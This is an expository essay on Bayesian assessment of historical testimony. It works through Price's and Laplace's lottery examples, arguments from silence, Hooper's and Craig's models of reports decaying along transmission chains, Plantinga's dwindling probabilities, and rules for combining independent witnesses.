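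Richard Price, the minister who had arranged the publication of Bayes's paper, replied to Hume in a 1767 essay, reprinted in John Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000). Price observed that almost any particular event is extremely improbable before anyone reports it. He imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and reports nine uncommon events, such as a death by lightning or a birth of triplets. A reader who rejected all nine reports because each event was rarer than a newspaper error would be treating a paper that is right six times in nine as if it were never right. Similarly, the odds against any particular lottery result are enormous, yet people rightly believe an ordinary report of one.

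Price is right about the lottery, but his figure for the newspaper relies on an unstated assumption. If two thirds of the paper's reports of uncommon facts are true, that fraction is already a posterior probability and accounts for the rarity of triplets. It applies to a new report only if that report resembles the earlier ones. A paper that is right two thirds of the time about triplets and lightning could be right far less often about people rising from the dead.

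In another of Price's examples, a witness who is wrong as often as right reports that a particular side of a die came up twice in two throws. The odds against this were 35 to 1 before the report, but Price gives it an even chance afterward. This is correct if the witness's errors are spread evenly over the other 35 outcomes. The probability of the report is then 0.5 if it is true and 0.5 / 35 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 35, so a witness who is wrong half the time can still provide fairly strong evidence.

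### Laplace's tickets

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how the result depends on the way a witness errs. In his example, someone draws one ticket from an urn containing 1,000, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten announces number 79. If 79 was drawn, the probability of this announcement is 0.9. If another ticket was drawn, the witness had to be wrong and also choose 79 from the 999 undrawn tickets, which has a probability of 0.1 / 999, or about 0.0001. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8,991. The prior odds are 1 to 999, so the posterior odds are 9 to 1 and the credence is 0.9, the same as the witness's reliability.

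Adding tickets to a lottery makes number 79 less likely to be drawn, but it makes a false report of 79 less likely in the same proportion, so the report is as credible as before.

If the witness has money on 79 and would name it in one out of nine false reports, the probability of a false announcement of 79 rises to 0.1 / 9, or about 0.011, and the credence that 79 won falls to 0.075. Laplace adds that the witness also has more reason to tell the truth if 79 really wins, but this can raise the credence to at most 10/121, or about 0.083.

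In another version, the urn contains 999 black balls and one white ball, and the witness reports a white one. A false report can no longer take 999 forms, because a witness who is wrong about a black ball will always say "white". The credence that the ball was white is therefore only about 0.009.

| Report by a witness who is right nine times in ten | Likelihood ratio, 1,000 items | Credence, 1,000 items | Credence, 1,000,000 items |
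|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 79, errors spread evenly | 8,991 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ticket 79, with a stake in it | 81 | 0.075 | 0.00008 |
| The one white ball | 9 | 0.009 | 0.000009 |

One formula covers all three cases. Let t be the probability that the witness reports correctly, n the number of items in the urn, and s the probability that a false report would take this particular form. Then

posterior odds = [t / (1 − t)] × 1 / [(n − 1) × s]

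Suppose a witness reports which of n equally likely outcomes occurred, and let s be the chance that a false report names this particular outcome. If errors are spread evenly over the false outcomes, s is 1 / (n − 1), and the posterior odds that the report is true don't depend on n. If s is fixed, because the witness has a bet on that outcome or because only one false report is possible, the odds shrink as n grows.

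Price claimed that when a witness who is wrong one time in ten reports that a black ball was drawn from a heap, the odds are 9 to 1 that it was black, whether the heap held 33 black balls and 67 white or one black and 99 white. He overlooked how rare black balls are in the second heap, where the credence should be 9/108, or about 0.083. Laplace, without naming anyone, wrote that common sense rejects the idea that an extraordinary fact deserves the same belief as an ordinary one from the same witness.

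Laplace, in *De la probabilité des témoignages* (1820), also separates lying from error. If p is the probability that the witness does not try to deceive and r the probability that the witness is not mistaken, the credence in the announced ticket is

pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (n − 1)

The second term covers a witness who misreads the ticket, decides to lie about it, and names the right number by accident. With p and r both at 0.95 and 1,000 tickets, the credence is 0.9025, and this possibility adds almost nothing. Laplace warned that errors are not spread evenly when some tickets look alike or when a liar prefers certain numbers, and that putting all such considerations into a formula would be very difficult.

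### Details that nobody had a reason to invent

Price had already seen that a witness's motives matter. He wrote that people would believe at once that ticket number 1500 was the first drawn in a lottery, but would hesitate to believe it of number 1, although the two are equally probable. Someone inventing a result to cause surprise would be much more likely to choose number 1.

He also imagined a group of people who have bet that a certain number will come first. If someone who knows about the bet comes in and announces that number, the group will doubt it, even if the person has no money on the result. If a stranger who knows nothing of the bet announces it, the group will believe it. The number is equally improbable in both cases, but the stranger had little reason to name it unless it had really come first.

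Suppose a harbour clerk records that a ship arrived with 212 sacks of wool. The prior probability of exactly 212 might be one in a thousand. If the clerk was not paid by the sack, a false entry could have contained almost any other number, so the credence in 212 should be close to the clerk's general reliability. If the owner would have faced a fine for landing fewer than 212 sacks, the same entry is much weaker evidence. Round or symbolic numbers, such as an army of 10,000 or a siege of forty days, need similar caution because writers use them when they don't know the true figure.

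A report can make an exact number believable even though that number was improbable beforehand, but the exactness doesn't make the witness more reliable. A liar can write "212 sacks" as easily as "a cargo of wool", and novelists routinely invent such details. A detail helps to show that the whole report is true only if the writer would have found it harder to produce had the event not happened, for example because they could not have known it any other way.

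### What Earman thinks of Hume

Earman argues that Hume's rule, on its most sensible reading, is almost empty. For testimony to make a miracle credible, the rule requires the testimony's falsehood to be less probable than the miracle. Given the testimony, these two probabilities add up to 1, so the rule only means that the testimony must make the miracle more probable than not. Hume's contemporary George Campbell had already called the rule "a most certain truth, though at the same time the least significant". Hume also wanted to subtract the weaker evidence from the stronger. Earman regards this as double counting, because the posterior probability already takes both into account.

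Earman also objects that Hume treats uniform experience as a proof, which gives any exception a probability of zero and so breaks Cromwell's rule. Physicists have never confirmed a proton decay, yet they spend money looking for one. Hume discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe in ice because he had never been anywhere cold. Hume thought the prince reasoned justly but could have been persuaded by strong testimony, and Earman sees no principled way for Hume to accept such testimony for ice but not for miracles.

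Earman sides partly with each man on whether unusual events weaken testimony. They weaken it when the case resembles the white ball, but not when it resembles the numbered tickets. A report that someone walked on a lake is like the white ball if the only alternative is an empty lake. It is closer to the numbered tickets if the witness could have seen any of several other things, such as a man hanging by thin wires from a balloon. For any fallible witness, some story is too improbable to believe on that witness's word, but for any story with a prior above zero, some possible witness could make it credible.

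Earman agrees with Hume about many actual miracle reports. If a miracle has a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰, the probability of a false report must be below about 10⁻²⁰ before the miracle becomes more probable than not, and religious enthusiasts are unlikely to meet that standard. Earman would not believe in alien abductions even if hundreds of millions of people reported them, though pieces of a flying saucer would sway him. He compares such reports to faith healing, where collective excitement can leave people unable to report accurately. He presents this as a personal opinion that would need support from empirical research, and complains that Hume turned a similar opinion into a philosophical principle.

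"Abject failure" seems too harsh. A rule can follow trivially from the theorem and still help people who forget to apply it, and many people judge a story only by how honest the witness seems. Tucker instead doubts that Earman's formulae are useful for assessing miracle stories, and thinks both sides neglected the methods biblical critics had developed for comparing explanations of a text.

### Can ordinary reports support an extraordinary one?

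Hume weighed uniform experience against testimony, but people know about most of that experience through testimony. Palonen (2016) models this situation in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, using n reports that a ball was black and one report that a ball was white. The frequency of white balls and the rate of false reports are both unknown, so Palonen spreads credence evenly over frequencies from 0 to 1 and error rates from 0 to 0.2.

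If someone had seen n black balls directly, the probability that the next would be white would be 1 / (n + 2), which approaches zero as n grows. If they had instead heard n reports of black balls and then one report of a white ball, their credence that this ball was really white would approach 0.5. A long run of reports of black balls makes white balls seem rare, but it also makes false reports seem rare, because unreliable witnesses would have said "white" now and then. When n is large, the model therefore treats a true report of a white ball and a false report of a black one as about equally likely.

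Palonen then adds reports of white balls that everyone knows to be false. With three of these and many reports of black balls, the credence falls to about 0.2. He concludes that Hume's appeal to false miracle stories has little force. But with many reports of black balls, his equations give a credence of about 1 / (k + 2), where k is the number of known false reports, so fifty false reports, which Hume could easily have supplied, would lower the credence to about 0.02.

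The result of 0.5 also depends on treating very low frequencies of white balls and very low error rates as equally plausible at the start, and on assuming that people are as reliable about uncommon events as about common ones. Palonen suspects that any other assumption about reliability would be biased. But Price, who was defending miracles, had already given a reason to assume that people are less reliable about marvels, since a marvellous story tempts them to deceive "in order to draw attention and excite wonder". If false reports of marvels were ten times as common as errors in ordinary reports, the credence would fall from 0.5 to about 0.09. Palonen's model is therefore more useful for a surprising laboratory measurement than for a resurrection, because in a laboratory the same people make routine and unusual reports with the same instruments.

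### When silence is evidence

A missing record can also be evidence. If finding a record would make an event more probable, then failing to find one must make it less probable, because the prior is a weighted average of the two possible posteriors:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

Yudkowsky's *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* gives an example of someone breaking this rule. In February 1942, Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He took it to mean that they were waiting to strike together. But sabotage would surely have increased his suspicion, so its absence should have reduced it, if only a little.

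How much a document's silence about an event counts as evidence against it depends on how probable a mention would have been if the event had happened. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, takes from John Lange (1966) three conditions for a strong argument from silence. A surviving document must leave out the event, its author must have meant to list every event of that kind, and the author could not have overlooked this one. Duncan's fictional example is Sherlock Holmes's inference that a horse thief was no stranger because the dog did not bark. Duncan points out that nobody in the story asks whether the dog was asleep, drugged or busy eating. Each possibility would make the dog's silence more probable even if a stranger had come.

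*Religion and Arguments from Silence* (Milstead 2018) explains how Timothy McGrew (2014) turned similar conditions into three probabilities: that the author noticed the event if it happened, that the author recorded it if they noticed it, and that the record survived if they made one. If each probability is 0.9, an event that happened would leave a surviving record with a probability of about 0.73. The absence of a record then raises the credence that the event did not happen from 0.5 to 0.79. If each probability is 0.67, the credence rises only to about 0.59.

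Silence is even weaker evidence when we know a source only through a later writer. In 1874 Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the fourth-century historian Eusebius never says that Papias mentioned them. For a mention to reach us, Papias and Eusebius each had to notice the relevant fact, record it, and have the record survive. If each of these six steps has a probability of 0.6, Eusebius's silence raises the credence that Papias did not know the two Gospels from 0.5 to only about 0.51.

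Pliny the Younger's letters about the eruption of Vesuvius in 79 CE show how badly a witness's silence can mislead. Pliny saw the eruption from across the bay, but as Vridar's *Miscellaneous point* (2018) notes, he never names Pompeii or Herculaneum. He comes closest when he mentions that the coast was thickly populated. Archaeologists have excavated both towns, so it would be wrong to infer from his silence that they survived. Pliny was writing about his uncle's death and his own escape, and had no reason to list the towns. If there was an even chance that he would leave out their names even if they were destroyed, his silence only roughly halves the odds that they were.

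Archaeologists can often make much stronger arguments from silence, according to Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, because people who live in one place for a generation leave a great deal of durable rubbish. Let α be the probability that a search finds traces from a period if they are there, and q the probability that stray traces from that period are present even though nobody lived there. Assuming that any settlement would have left traces, finding none favours the view that the site was empty by a ratio of

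(1 − αq) / (1 − α)

When q is 0.1, an excavation with a 0.8 chance of finding the traces gives a ratio of 4.6. A survey on foot with a 0.2 chance gives about 1.2, and a search for rare fossils with a 0.1 chance gives 1.1. The ratio rises steeply as the search becomes more thorough, reaching about 90 when the chance of finding the traces is 0.99.

In the early 1930s Judith Marquet-Krause excavated et-Tell in Palestine, which most scholars identified as Ai, a city that Joshua's army destroys in the Bible. She found remains from earlier and later periods but practically none from the Middle or Late Bronze Age, when the conquest would have taken place. Many scholars concluded that the battle had not happened. Thirty years later Joseph Callaway dug more widely and confirmed her result, and his trial digs at other possible sites for Ai found no settlement from the right period either. Archaeologists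 had reported a few potsherds at et-Tell that might have been from the missing periods, but dismissed them as strays. With q above zero, one or two stray sherds are unsurprising at an empty site, but a city would very probably have left many more.

Even a thorough search supports a conclusion only about the places searched. For many years archaeologists found no sign of people in the Americas before about 13,500 years ago, and took this as support for the theory that nobody had arrived earlier. Later finds at other sites have strongly challenged that theory. Coelacanths, a kind of fish, disappear from the fossil record 66 million years ago, so palaeontologists thought they had died out with the dinosaurs. Then someone caught a live one in 1938.

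## How a report loses reliability as it is passed on

A historian who reads about the burned town hall is rarely reading the chronicler's original manuscript. Someone copied the chronicle, someone else copied the copy, and an editor printed the result. A report's *transmission chain* is the series of witnesses, authors, copyists and editors who passed it down to the present, and any of them can introduce an error.

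### Hooper's twelve hands

George Hooper's *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, published anonymously in the Royal Society's journal in 1699, measures belief by how much someone would pay for insurance. Suppose a messenger tells a man that he has been left £1,200. If the man trusts the messenger completely, he will pay nothing to insure himself against the news being wrong. If he would pay up to £200, the news is worth £1,000 to him, and he has five sixths of certainty. If he instead hears the news from a second, equally trustworthy messenger who knows it only from the first, he has five sixths of that, or 25/36 of certainty (about 69%).

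Hooper noticed that money due in the future loses value in the same way. At 6 per cent interest, £106 due next year is worth £100 now, and a sum due in twelve years is worth about half its face value. So if each reporter passes on 100/106 of the certainty he receives, the certainty of the report falls to about half after twelve reporters. If each passes on 100/101, this takes 70 reporters, and if each passes on 1000/1001, it takes 695 by Hooper's calculation.

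Hooper supposed that an oral tradition is retold once every twenty years. If each retelling keeps 100/106 of the story's credibility, that credibility falls to one half after 240 years. He thought that the written copies made in one place could survive for a hundred years, perhaps two hundred, and still deserve 100/101 of certainty. At that rate, a written report falls to one half after seventy rounds of copying, which take 7,000 to 14,000 years. He expected several agreeing lines of copies to preserve credibility even longer.

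Hooper also saw that any single detail of a story is more reliable than the whole. If a listener is five-sixths certain that six equally notable details are all correct, Hooper put the odds that any given one is correct at 35 to 1. Assuming there is at most one mistake, the chance of a mistake is one in six, and the chance that it falls on that detail is also one in six, so the detail has a 1 in 36 chance of being wrong. Similarly, a long manuscript may well contain a wrong letter, but a mistake that changes the meaning is less likely, and one that changes the meaning of a given sentence is less likely still.

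### Craig's date for the Second Coming

Craig, also a clergyman, published his own calculation in the same year. His *Principes mathématiques de théologie chrétienne* (the title of a 2011 French translation of his Latin book) measures the strength of a history in units of one eyewitness's spoken testimony. Each retelling subtracts a tenth of a unit. The passage of time also reduces the strength, at an increasing rate, because Craig thought of doubt as a steady force pushing on the mind. The doubt due to time therefore grows with the square of the time elapsed, like the distance covered by a falling stone. It subtracts a hundredth of a unit over the first fifty years and four hundredths over the first hundred.

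On these figures, a story that four witnesses passed on only by word of mouth would be worth nothing by the year 800. Craig gave a written account ten times the value of a spoken one, so the four Gospels began at 40 units. He supposed that a copy lasts 200 years and that each new copy costs a hundredth of a unit. After T years the strength of the history is then

P = 40 − (T/200 − 1)/100 − (T/50)²/100

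Craig calculated that in 1696 the Gospel story was as credible to a reader as it would have been to someone in Christ's own time who had heard it from about 28 disciples. By his calculation, its credibility would reach zero around 3150. In Luke's Gospel, Jesus asks whether the Son of Man will find faith on earth when he comes, and Craig inferred that Christ must return before that date, though probably not long before. He meant this to correct people who expected the world to end soon.

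The date depends on constants that Craig simply chose, though he thought they were close to the truth. If time lowered P only a quarter as much, P would reach zero around 6300 instead. *Craig, John* (Dale, 2004), an entry in the Oxford Dictionary of National Biography, quotes an early critic who called the book "scandalous and prophane" and an 1837 encyclopaedia that called it "a very silly attempt to apply numerical reasoning to historical evidence".

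Stephen Stigler, a historian of statistics, was kinder to Craig and, as Dale explains, reads his P as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of the testimony we now have. This makes sense of why Craig adds up witnesses, and it changes the meaning of the year 3150. A log-likelihood ratio of zero is a likelihood ratio of 1, so the Gospels would give a reader in that year no reason to believe or disbelieve the history.

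The defence only partly succeeds. In *Forecasting the Second Coming*, the newsletter writer benarmus finds the resemblance between Craig's quantity and a log-likelihood ratio mostly superficial, partly because the ratio can be negative and Craig did not think his quantity could be. Craig's formula does go below zero after the year 3150, and on Stigler's reading the Gospels would then become evidence against the events they describe. This contradicts Craig's own correct argument, a few pages earlier, that the strength of a history never vanishes completely and only becomes too faint to notice.

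### Where a long chain ends

Hooper's rule also fails for long chains of reports. If each reporter preserves 100/106 of the certainty, the share left is about 0.25 after 24 reporters and 0.06 after 48. Suppose the 48th reports that a certain king was present at a battle. If the credence that he was present is 0.06, the credence that he was absent is 0.94. But if the 48th had reported that he was absent, the same reasoning would give a credence of 0.94 that he was present. The rule therefore implies, absurdly, that a report passed through 48 careless people is strong evidence for its opposite.

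A failure in the chain does not prove that the story is false. Reichenbach made the same objection to Lewis, that a claim may be true even if the evidence for it has failed. Hooper's 0.06 is closer to the probability that nobody garbled the story than to the probability that the story is true. If somebody did garble it, the listener has learned almost nothing and should return to the prior.

For a yes-or-no claim the correct figure is easy to derive. Suppose each person reverses the message with probability e, and let c be the probability that one person's version is correct. The next version is correct if the first was right and the second person kept it, or if the first was wrong and the second person reversed it back by accident:

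new c = c(1 − e) + (1 − c)e

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives

2(new c) − 1 = (1 − 2e)(2c − 1)

The quantity 2c − 1 is the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong. It starts at 1, and each link multiplies it by 1 − 2e, so after n links it equals r = (1 − 2e)ⁿ. The final report is therefore right with probability (1 + r)/2 and wrong with probability (1 − r)/2, and its likelihood ratio is

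(1 + r) / (1 − r)

With an error rate of e = 0.01 per link and n = 12 links, r is about 0.78 and the likelihood ratio is about 8. With a single link, the ratio would be 99.

Many reports choose among more than two possibilities, such as a name, a date or a place. If there are m equally likely contents and an error is equally likely to produce any of the wrong ones, the same method gives

r = [1 − em/(m − 1)]ⁿ and likelihood ratio = [1 + (m − 1)r] / (1 − r)

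With 1,000 possible contents and twelve links that each have an error rate of 0.01, the likelihood ratio is about 7,800. The ratio is high because the story has a probability of about 0.886 of arriving intact and, as with Laplace's tickets, an error seldom produces this particular story when another one was true.

| Links | Yes or no: likelihood ratio | Yes or no: credence from a prior of 0.5 | 1,000 contents: likelihood ratio | 1,000 contents: credence from a prior of 0.001 | Hooper's share |
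|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.99 | 99,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 8.3 | 0.89 | 7,800 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 70 | 1.6 | 0.62 | 980 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 300 | 1.005 | 0.501 | 52 | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.001 | almost 0 |

Laplace worked out the credences for a chain like this in 1820 and showed that they approach the prior as the chain grows. He also found that Hooper's multiplication is correct only when the number of possible contents is infinite. The table shows how good an approximation it is for 1,000 contents. The difference matters only when Hooper's share falls close to the prior. Even odds, which Hooper called an "equal lay", can still reflect strong evidence, since a report of one content in a thousand that deserves a credence of one half has multiplied the odds by about a thousand.

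Laplace added that monuments and printing can reduce this loss of reliability over time but never abolish it. Strictly, the loss comes from copying. A letter that lies in a dry cave for a thousand years may rot, but nobody has had a chance to rewrite it. Hooper's method, which counts the people who pass a report on, is better in this respect than Craig's, which also lowers the report's credibility as time passes.

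### When errors prefer a famous name

The figure of 7,800 depends on errors being random, but real errors often go in the same direction. For example, people forget who made a clever remark and attribute it to someone well known for them.

Suppose any of 1,000 people might have made a certain remark, and each copyist has a 0.01 probability of changing the name attached to it. Half of the changes substitute the same famous wit, whose name nobody then alters. After twelve links, a remark by somebody else has a probability of about 0.06 of carrying the wit's name, while a remark the wit really made is certain to carry it. The wit's name therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 17, which raises a prior of 0.001 to less than 0.02. If the other errors are spread evenly among the remaining names, an obscure name at the end of the same chain has a likelihood ratio of about 16,000, because so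 few mistakes lead to it.

Retelling can change stories more often in one direction than the other. If a narrow escape sometimes becomes a miracle in the retelling and a miracle hardly ever becomes a narrow escape, a miracle story that has passed through many people is weak evidence of a miracle, even if each person is fairly reliable. Similarly, when manuscripts of an ancient text disagree, editors tend to prefer the harder reading, because copyists more often replaced a strange word with a familiar one than the reverse.

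### Plantinga's dwindling probabilities

Arguments can form chains as well. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), the philosopher Plantinga used this to argue that historical evidence alone cannot justify Christian belief. He is a Christian himself and thinks the belief has a different source.

He introduces the idea with a party. Paul will be there with probability 0.9, and if Paul is there, Eleonore will be with probability 0.9. So the probability that Eleonore is there is at least 0.81. If Vonnie comes with probability 0.8 when Eleonore does, and Jim with probability 0.95 when Vonnie does, the figure for Jim is at least 0.616. Plantinga then applies the method to the central claims of Christianity, estimating the probability of each step given the background knowledge and all the steps before it:

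| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| God exists | 0.9 |
| God would make some revelation to humankind | 0.9 to 1 |
| Jesus's teachings could be sensibly extended to the central Christian claims | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| In raising him, God endorsed his teachings | 0.9 |
| The extension of those teachings is true | 0.7 to 0.9 |

The lowest values multiply to 0.21 and the midpoints to 0.35. Plantinga regards these estimates as generous and admits that exact numbers are ludicrous here, but he thinks somewhat higher ones would not change the result much. His principle of dwindling probabilities is that a historian who has shown one step to be probable can't add it to the background knowledge as if it were certain, but must keep multiplying the probabilities.

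The warning is sound, but the product is only a minimum, as Plantinga acknowledges, because Eleonore might come without Paul. Richard Swinburne, whose book *Revelation* was Plantinga's main target, observes in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"* (2004) that the probabilities of the other routes to the conclusion have to be added in. He also points out that the probability need not fall much over a long argument. If 90 widgets picked at random from 100 are all red, the probability that the remaining ten are red too might be 0.9, which requires the ten successive steps to have an average probability above 0.98.

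Timothy and Lydia McGrew raised a more serious objection in papers from 2004 onward. McGrew (2018), in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, sums it up by saying that Plantinga confuses a prior with a posterior. Plantinga starts with the probability that God exists given general background knowledge, then multiplies it by further probabilities, so no later result can exceed it. But a historical argument for the resurrection adds new evidence, the testimony of people who said they saw Jesus alive. If that testimony makes the resurrection more probable, it also makes God's existence more probable, which raises the upper limit on the later results.

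In Plantinga's party example, suppose Eleonore never goes anywhere without Paul, so the credence that she is there is exactly 0.81. Then someone sends a photograph of her at the party, which is 100 times as probable if she is there as if she is not. This raises the credence that she is there to 0.998, well above the initial 0.9 for Paul, and the credence that Paul is there to 0.999. If Plantinga's background knowledge already includes all the historical evidence, as he could answer, then his figure for God's existence should also reflect the testimony, but he settles that figure before he considers any testimony.

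Thomas Crisp tried to save a version of the argument in 2009. If the resurrection was an act of God, the credence in it can't exceed the credence that God exists on the same evidence. Crisp doubted that the historical evidence makes God's existence much more probable, since nobody knows how probable such evidence would be if there were a god. If it is at most twice as probable with a god as without one, a prior of 0.5 rises to at most 0.67. McGrew replies that a likelihood ratio can be enormous even when its numerator is small or hard to estimate. She imagines receiving an email about philosophy from a man in Croatia, a country she has never heard of. She has no idea how likely Croatians are to write to her, but it would be absurd to conclude that the email is no evidence that Croatians exist.

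The McGrews seem right about the structure. How strongly the testimony supports a resurrection then depends on how probable that testimony would have been without one. McGrew thinks this probability is extremely low, but anyone who shares Earman's opinion of religious enthusiasts will think it much higher, so the dispute is again about how reliable the first witnesses were.

Another reply, *Plantinga and the Bayesian Justification of Beliefs* (Portugal, 2012), fails because it conditionalizes on something a sceptic has not learned. It starts with a sceptic whose credence in Christianity is 0.1 and treats Plantinga's first three steps as pieces of evidence, which raise that credence to 0.45, then 0.81, then 0.91. The arithmetic is correct, but the first piece of evidence is that God exists. Conditionalizing on that is the shortcut Plantinga warned against.

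### When support does not pass along

Plantinga estimated the probability of each step given all the earlier ones. Looking only at neighbouring steps can mislead, because one claim can support a second, and the second a third, without the first supporting the third.

Suppose that of 1,000 men in a town, 100 served in the army. Twenty of those died in battle, and 50 others lived to draw a veteran's pension. Learning that a man was a soldier raises the probability that he died in battle from 0.02 to 0.2. A record of his pension shows that he was a soldier, but it lowers the probability that he died in battle to zero.

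The inference fails because the pension still matters once we know that the man was a soldier. Support is sure to pass along a chain if the middle claim *screens off* the first from the third. This means that once we know whether the middle claim is true, the first makes no further difference to the probability of the third. If p, q and r are the three claims, screening off requires

P(r | q and p) = P(r | q) and P(r | not-q and p) = P(r | not-q)

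A copyist who knows nothing about a battle except what is in his manuscript meets this condition, because given the manuscript, his copy will come out the same way whether or not the battle happened. A wartime censor may not meet it, for example if he strikes true reports of defeats out of soldiers' diaries before publication but leaves false rumours alone. A defeat makes a mention in a diary more probable, and a mention in the diary makes a mention in the published version more probable. But every published report of a defeat is false, so the published mention is evidence that the defeat did not happen.

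Support can pass along a chain of claims even without screening off. William Roche showed in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* (2012) that it is enough if the first claim does not lower the probability of the third, whether the middle claim is true or false. For example, when a copyist corrects his manuscript from a reliable inscription, screening off fails but support still passes along the chain.

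Even when support does pass along, it shrinks. With screening off,

P(r | p) − P(r) = [P(q | p) − P(q)] × [P(r | q) − P(r | not-q)]

The last bracket is below 1 unless the middle claim completely settles the third. In the yes-or-no chain it is (1 − e) − e, the factor 1 − 2e from before. In *Dwindling Confirmation*, Roche and Shogenji prove that the first claim supports the third less than it supports the second on a wide range of measures of support, and they apply the result to testimony. So a piece of evidence loses force as it travels down a chain. Plantinga was right that something dwindles, but the credence in the conclusion can still rise when new evidence arrives.

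### From a paperback to the Rubicon

In January 49 BCE Julius Caesar began a civil war by leading his troops across the Rubicon, a small river on the border of Italy. A reader reads in a paperback translation of the Roman biographer Suetonius that Caesar said "the die is cast" as he crossed. How much does the page support the claim that he said it?

Suetonius wrote around 120 CE, about 170 years after the event, so he must have relied on earlier accounts. The oldest surviving manuscript of his biographies dates from the ninth century. All the manuscripts lack the opening of the life of Caesar, which suggests that they descend from one damaged copy, now lost. A modern editor compared the manuscripts and printed a Latin text, which a translator then worked from.

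For each link, the reader needs the probability that the remark passes on if it is there, and the probability that it turns up if it is not. These figures are invented:

| Link | Passes on if present | Turns up if absent | Likelihood ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar's words to an early written account | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 |
| Early account to Suetonius | 0.6 | 0.01 | 14.0 |
| Suetonius to the damaged copy | 0.95 | 0.001 | 13.4 |
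| Damaged copy to the modern edition | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 13.3 |
| Edition to the paperback | 0.998 | 0.0001 | 13.3 |

The 0.02 in the first row is fairly high because ancient writers liked to invent memorable remarks for generals at important moments. For the second row, if Caesar made the remark, the probability that Suetonius has it is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.305. If he did not, it is 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0218. Dividing the first probability by the second gives about 14. The later rows repeat the calculation. The calculation assumes screening off, which seems safe for the copyists, since a ninth-century monk had no independent knowledge of what Caesar said at the Rubicon.

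If the reader gives the remark a prior of 0.05, reading the page raises its probability to about 0.41. Reading Suetonius's own manuscript would have raised it to 0.42. Nearly all the doubt arose in the first 170 years, which reduced the likelihood ratio to 14, and some 1,900 years of copying, editing and translating have added almost none. Craig assumed instead that doubt grows faster as a history ages.

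The claim that Caesar crossed the river at all reaches the reader by the same route, but an early writer could hardly have invented an invasion that thousands of living people would have remembered. If the first row becomes 0.95 and 0.001, and the second 0.95 and 0.002, the likelihood ratio is 950 after the first link and about 210 at the end. The copyists now affect the result more because the ratio is higher before the text reaches them. In a chain like this, the final ratio can never exceed the ratio of any single link, so improving the later links does little for a claim whose first link is as weak as the remark's.

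The exact wording is less certain than the remark itself. Manuscripts of Suetonius have *iacta alea est*, "the die is cast". Erasmus suggested adding one letter to make *esto*, "let the die be cast", so the wording can vary between editions. The Greek biographer Plutarch, writing a little before Suetonius, also has "let the die be cast", and says that Caesar spoke in Greek. Asinius Pollio, who was with Caesar at the river, wrote a history, now lost, that both biographers may have used. If they did, Plutarch's version makes it more probable that the remark was in Pollio's history, but adds little evidence that Caesar said it.

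## How to combine several sources and test their independence

Plutarch's version of Caesar's remark would be much stronger evidence if Plutarch and Suetonius had relied on different witnesses at the river instead of both reading Pollio.

*Independent sources* are sources whose errors are unrelated, so that once the truth of the claim is fixed, one report tells nothing about the other. Two honest witnesses to a fire will usually agree, because both of them saw it. They are independent if a false report by one would not make a false report by the other any more likely, and the same goes for true reports. The probability of getting both reports is then the product of their separate probabilities, whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratios multiply:

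posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of the first source × ratio of the second

Suppose several independent witnesses each have a likelihood ratio of 5. Two who agree have a combined ratio of 25, three have 125 and five have 3,125. A claim with a prior probability of 0.01 rises to 0.20 after two witnesses, 0.56 after three and 0.97 after five.

### Hooper's rule for agreeing witnesses

Hooper had a different rule, in which each new witness supplies a fraction of the certainty still missing. If one witness gives 5/6 of certainty, a second of the same quality supplies 5/6 of the remaining 1/6, so the two together give 35/36. A third raises this to 215/216. Ten witnesses who each give only half of certainty together give 1023/1024.

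The last figure looks wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a witness who is right half the time is no more reliable than a coin toss, so ten such witnesses giving the same answer is no evidence that the answer is true.

In *Mémoire sur l'application du Calcul des probabilités à la valeur du témoignage* (1797), Prevost and Lhuilier explained Hooper's mistake and credited the correction to Johann Heinrich Lambert. If two witnesses each tell the truth five times in six, then out of 36 equally likely combinations, both are right in 25, both are wrong in one, and exactly one is right in the other ten. Hooper removes only the case in which both are wrong, which gives 35 out of 36, or about 0.972. But the two witnesses agree, and they would contradict each other if only one were right. Removing those ten cases as well leaves 25 out of 26, or about 0.962.

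If the first witness makes v true statements for every m false ones, and the second makes v′ for every m′, the credence in what they agree on is

vv′ / (vv′ + mm′)

This is Bayes's theorem with an unstated prior of one half. For ten witnesses who are right half the time, the same method gives one half. The two men attribute the original error to Jacob Bernoulli and cite Hooper's paper as a repetition of it, although Hooper published in 1699 and Bernoulli's book came out in 1713.

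Lambert's full formula allows for empty statements, which a witness makes carelessly about something he barely knows. If each witness's missing sixth consists entirely of empty statements, the formula gives exactly Hooper's figure of 35/36. The remaining 1/36 is then the chance that neither witness knew anything, not the chance that the claim is false.

Prevost and Lhuilier also show that equally reliable witnesses on opposite sides cancel in pairs, so seven against five count for as much as two unopposed witnesses. By the same rule, so do 102 against 100. That is hard to believe because of the assumption that every witness is right five times in six. About 34 of 202 such witnesses should be wrong, and a hundred wrong ones would be practically impossible. Anyone faced with such a split should conclude that the witnesses are much less reliable than assumed.

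Agreement between sources can also make up for some of the credibility lost in long chains. Hooper thought that ten separate oral traditions, each passed through twelve links over 240 years and left with a credibility of only one half, would give odds of more than 1,000 to 1 if they agreed. For a yes-or-no claim, each of these chains has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, so ten independent chains that agree have a combined ratio of about 124.

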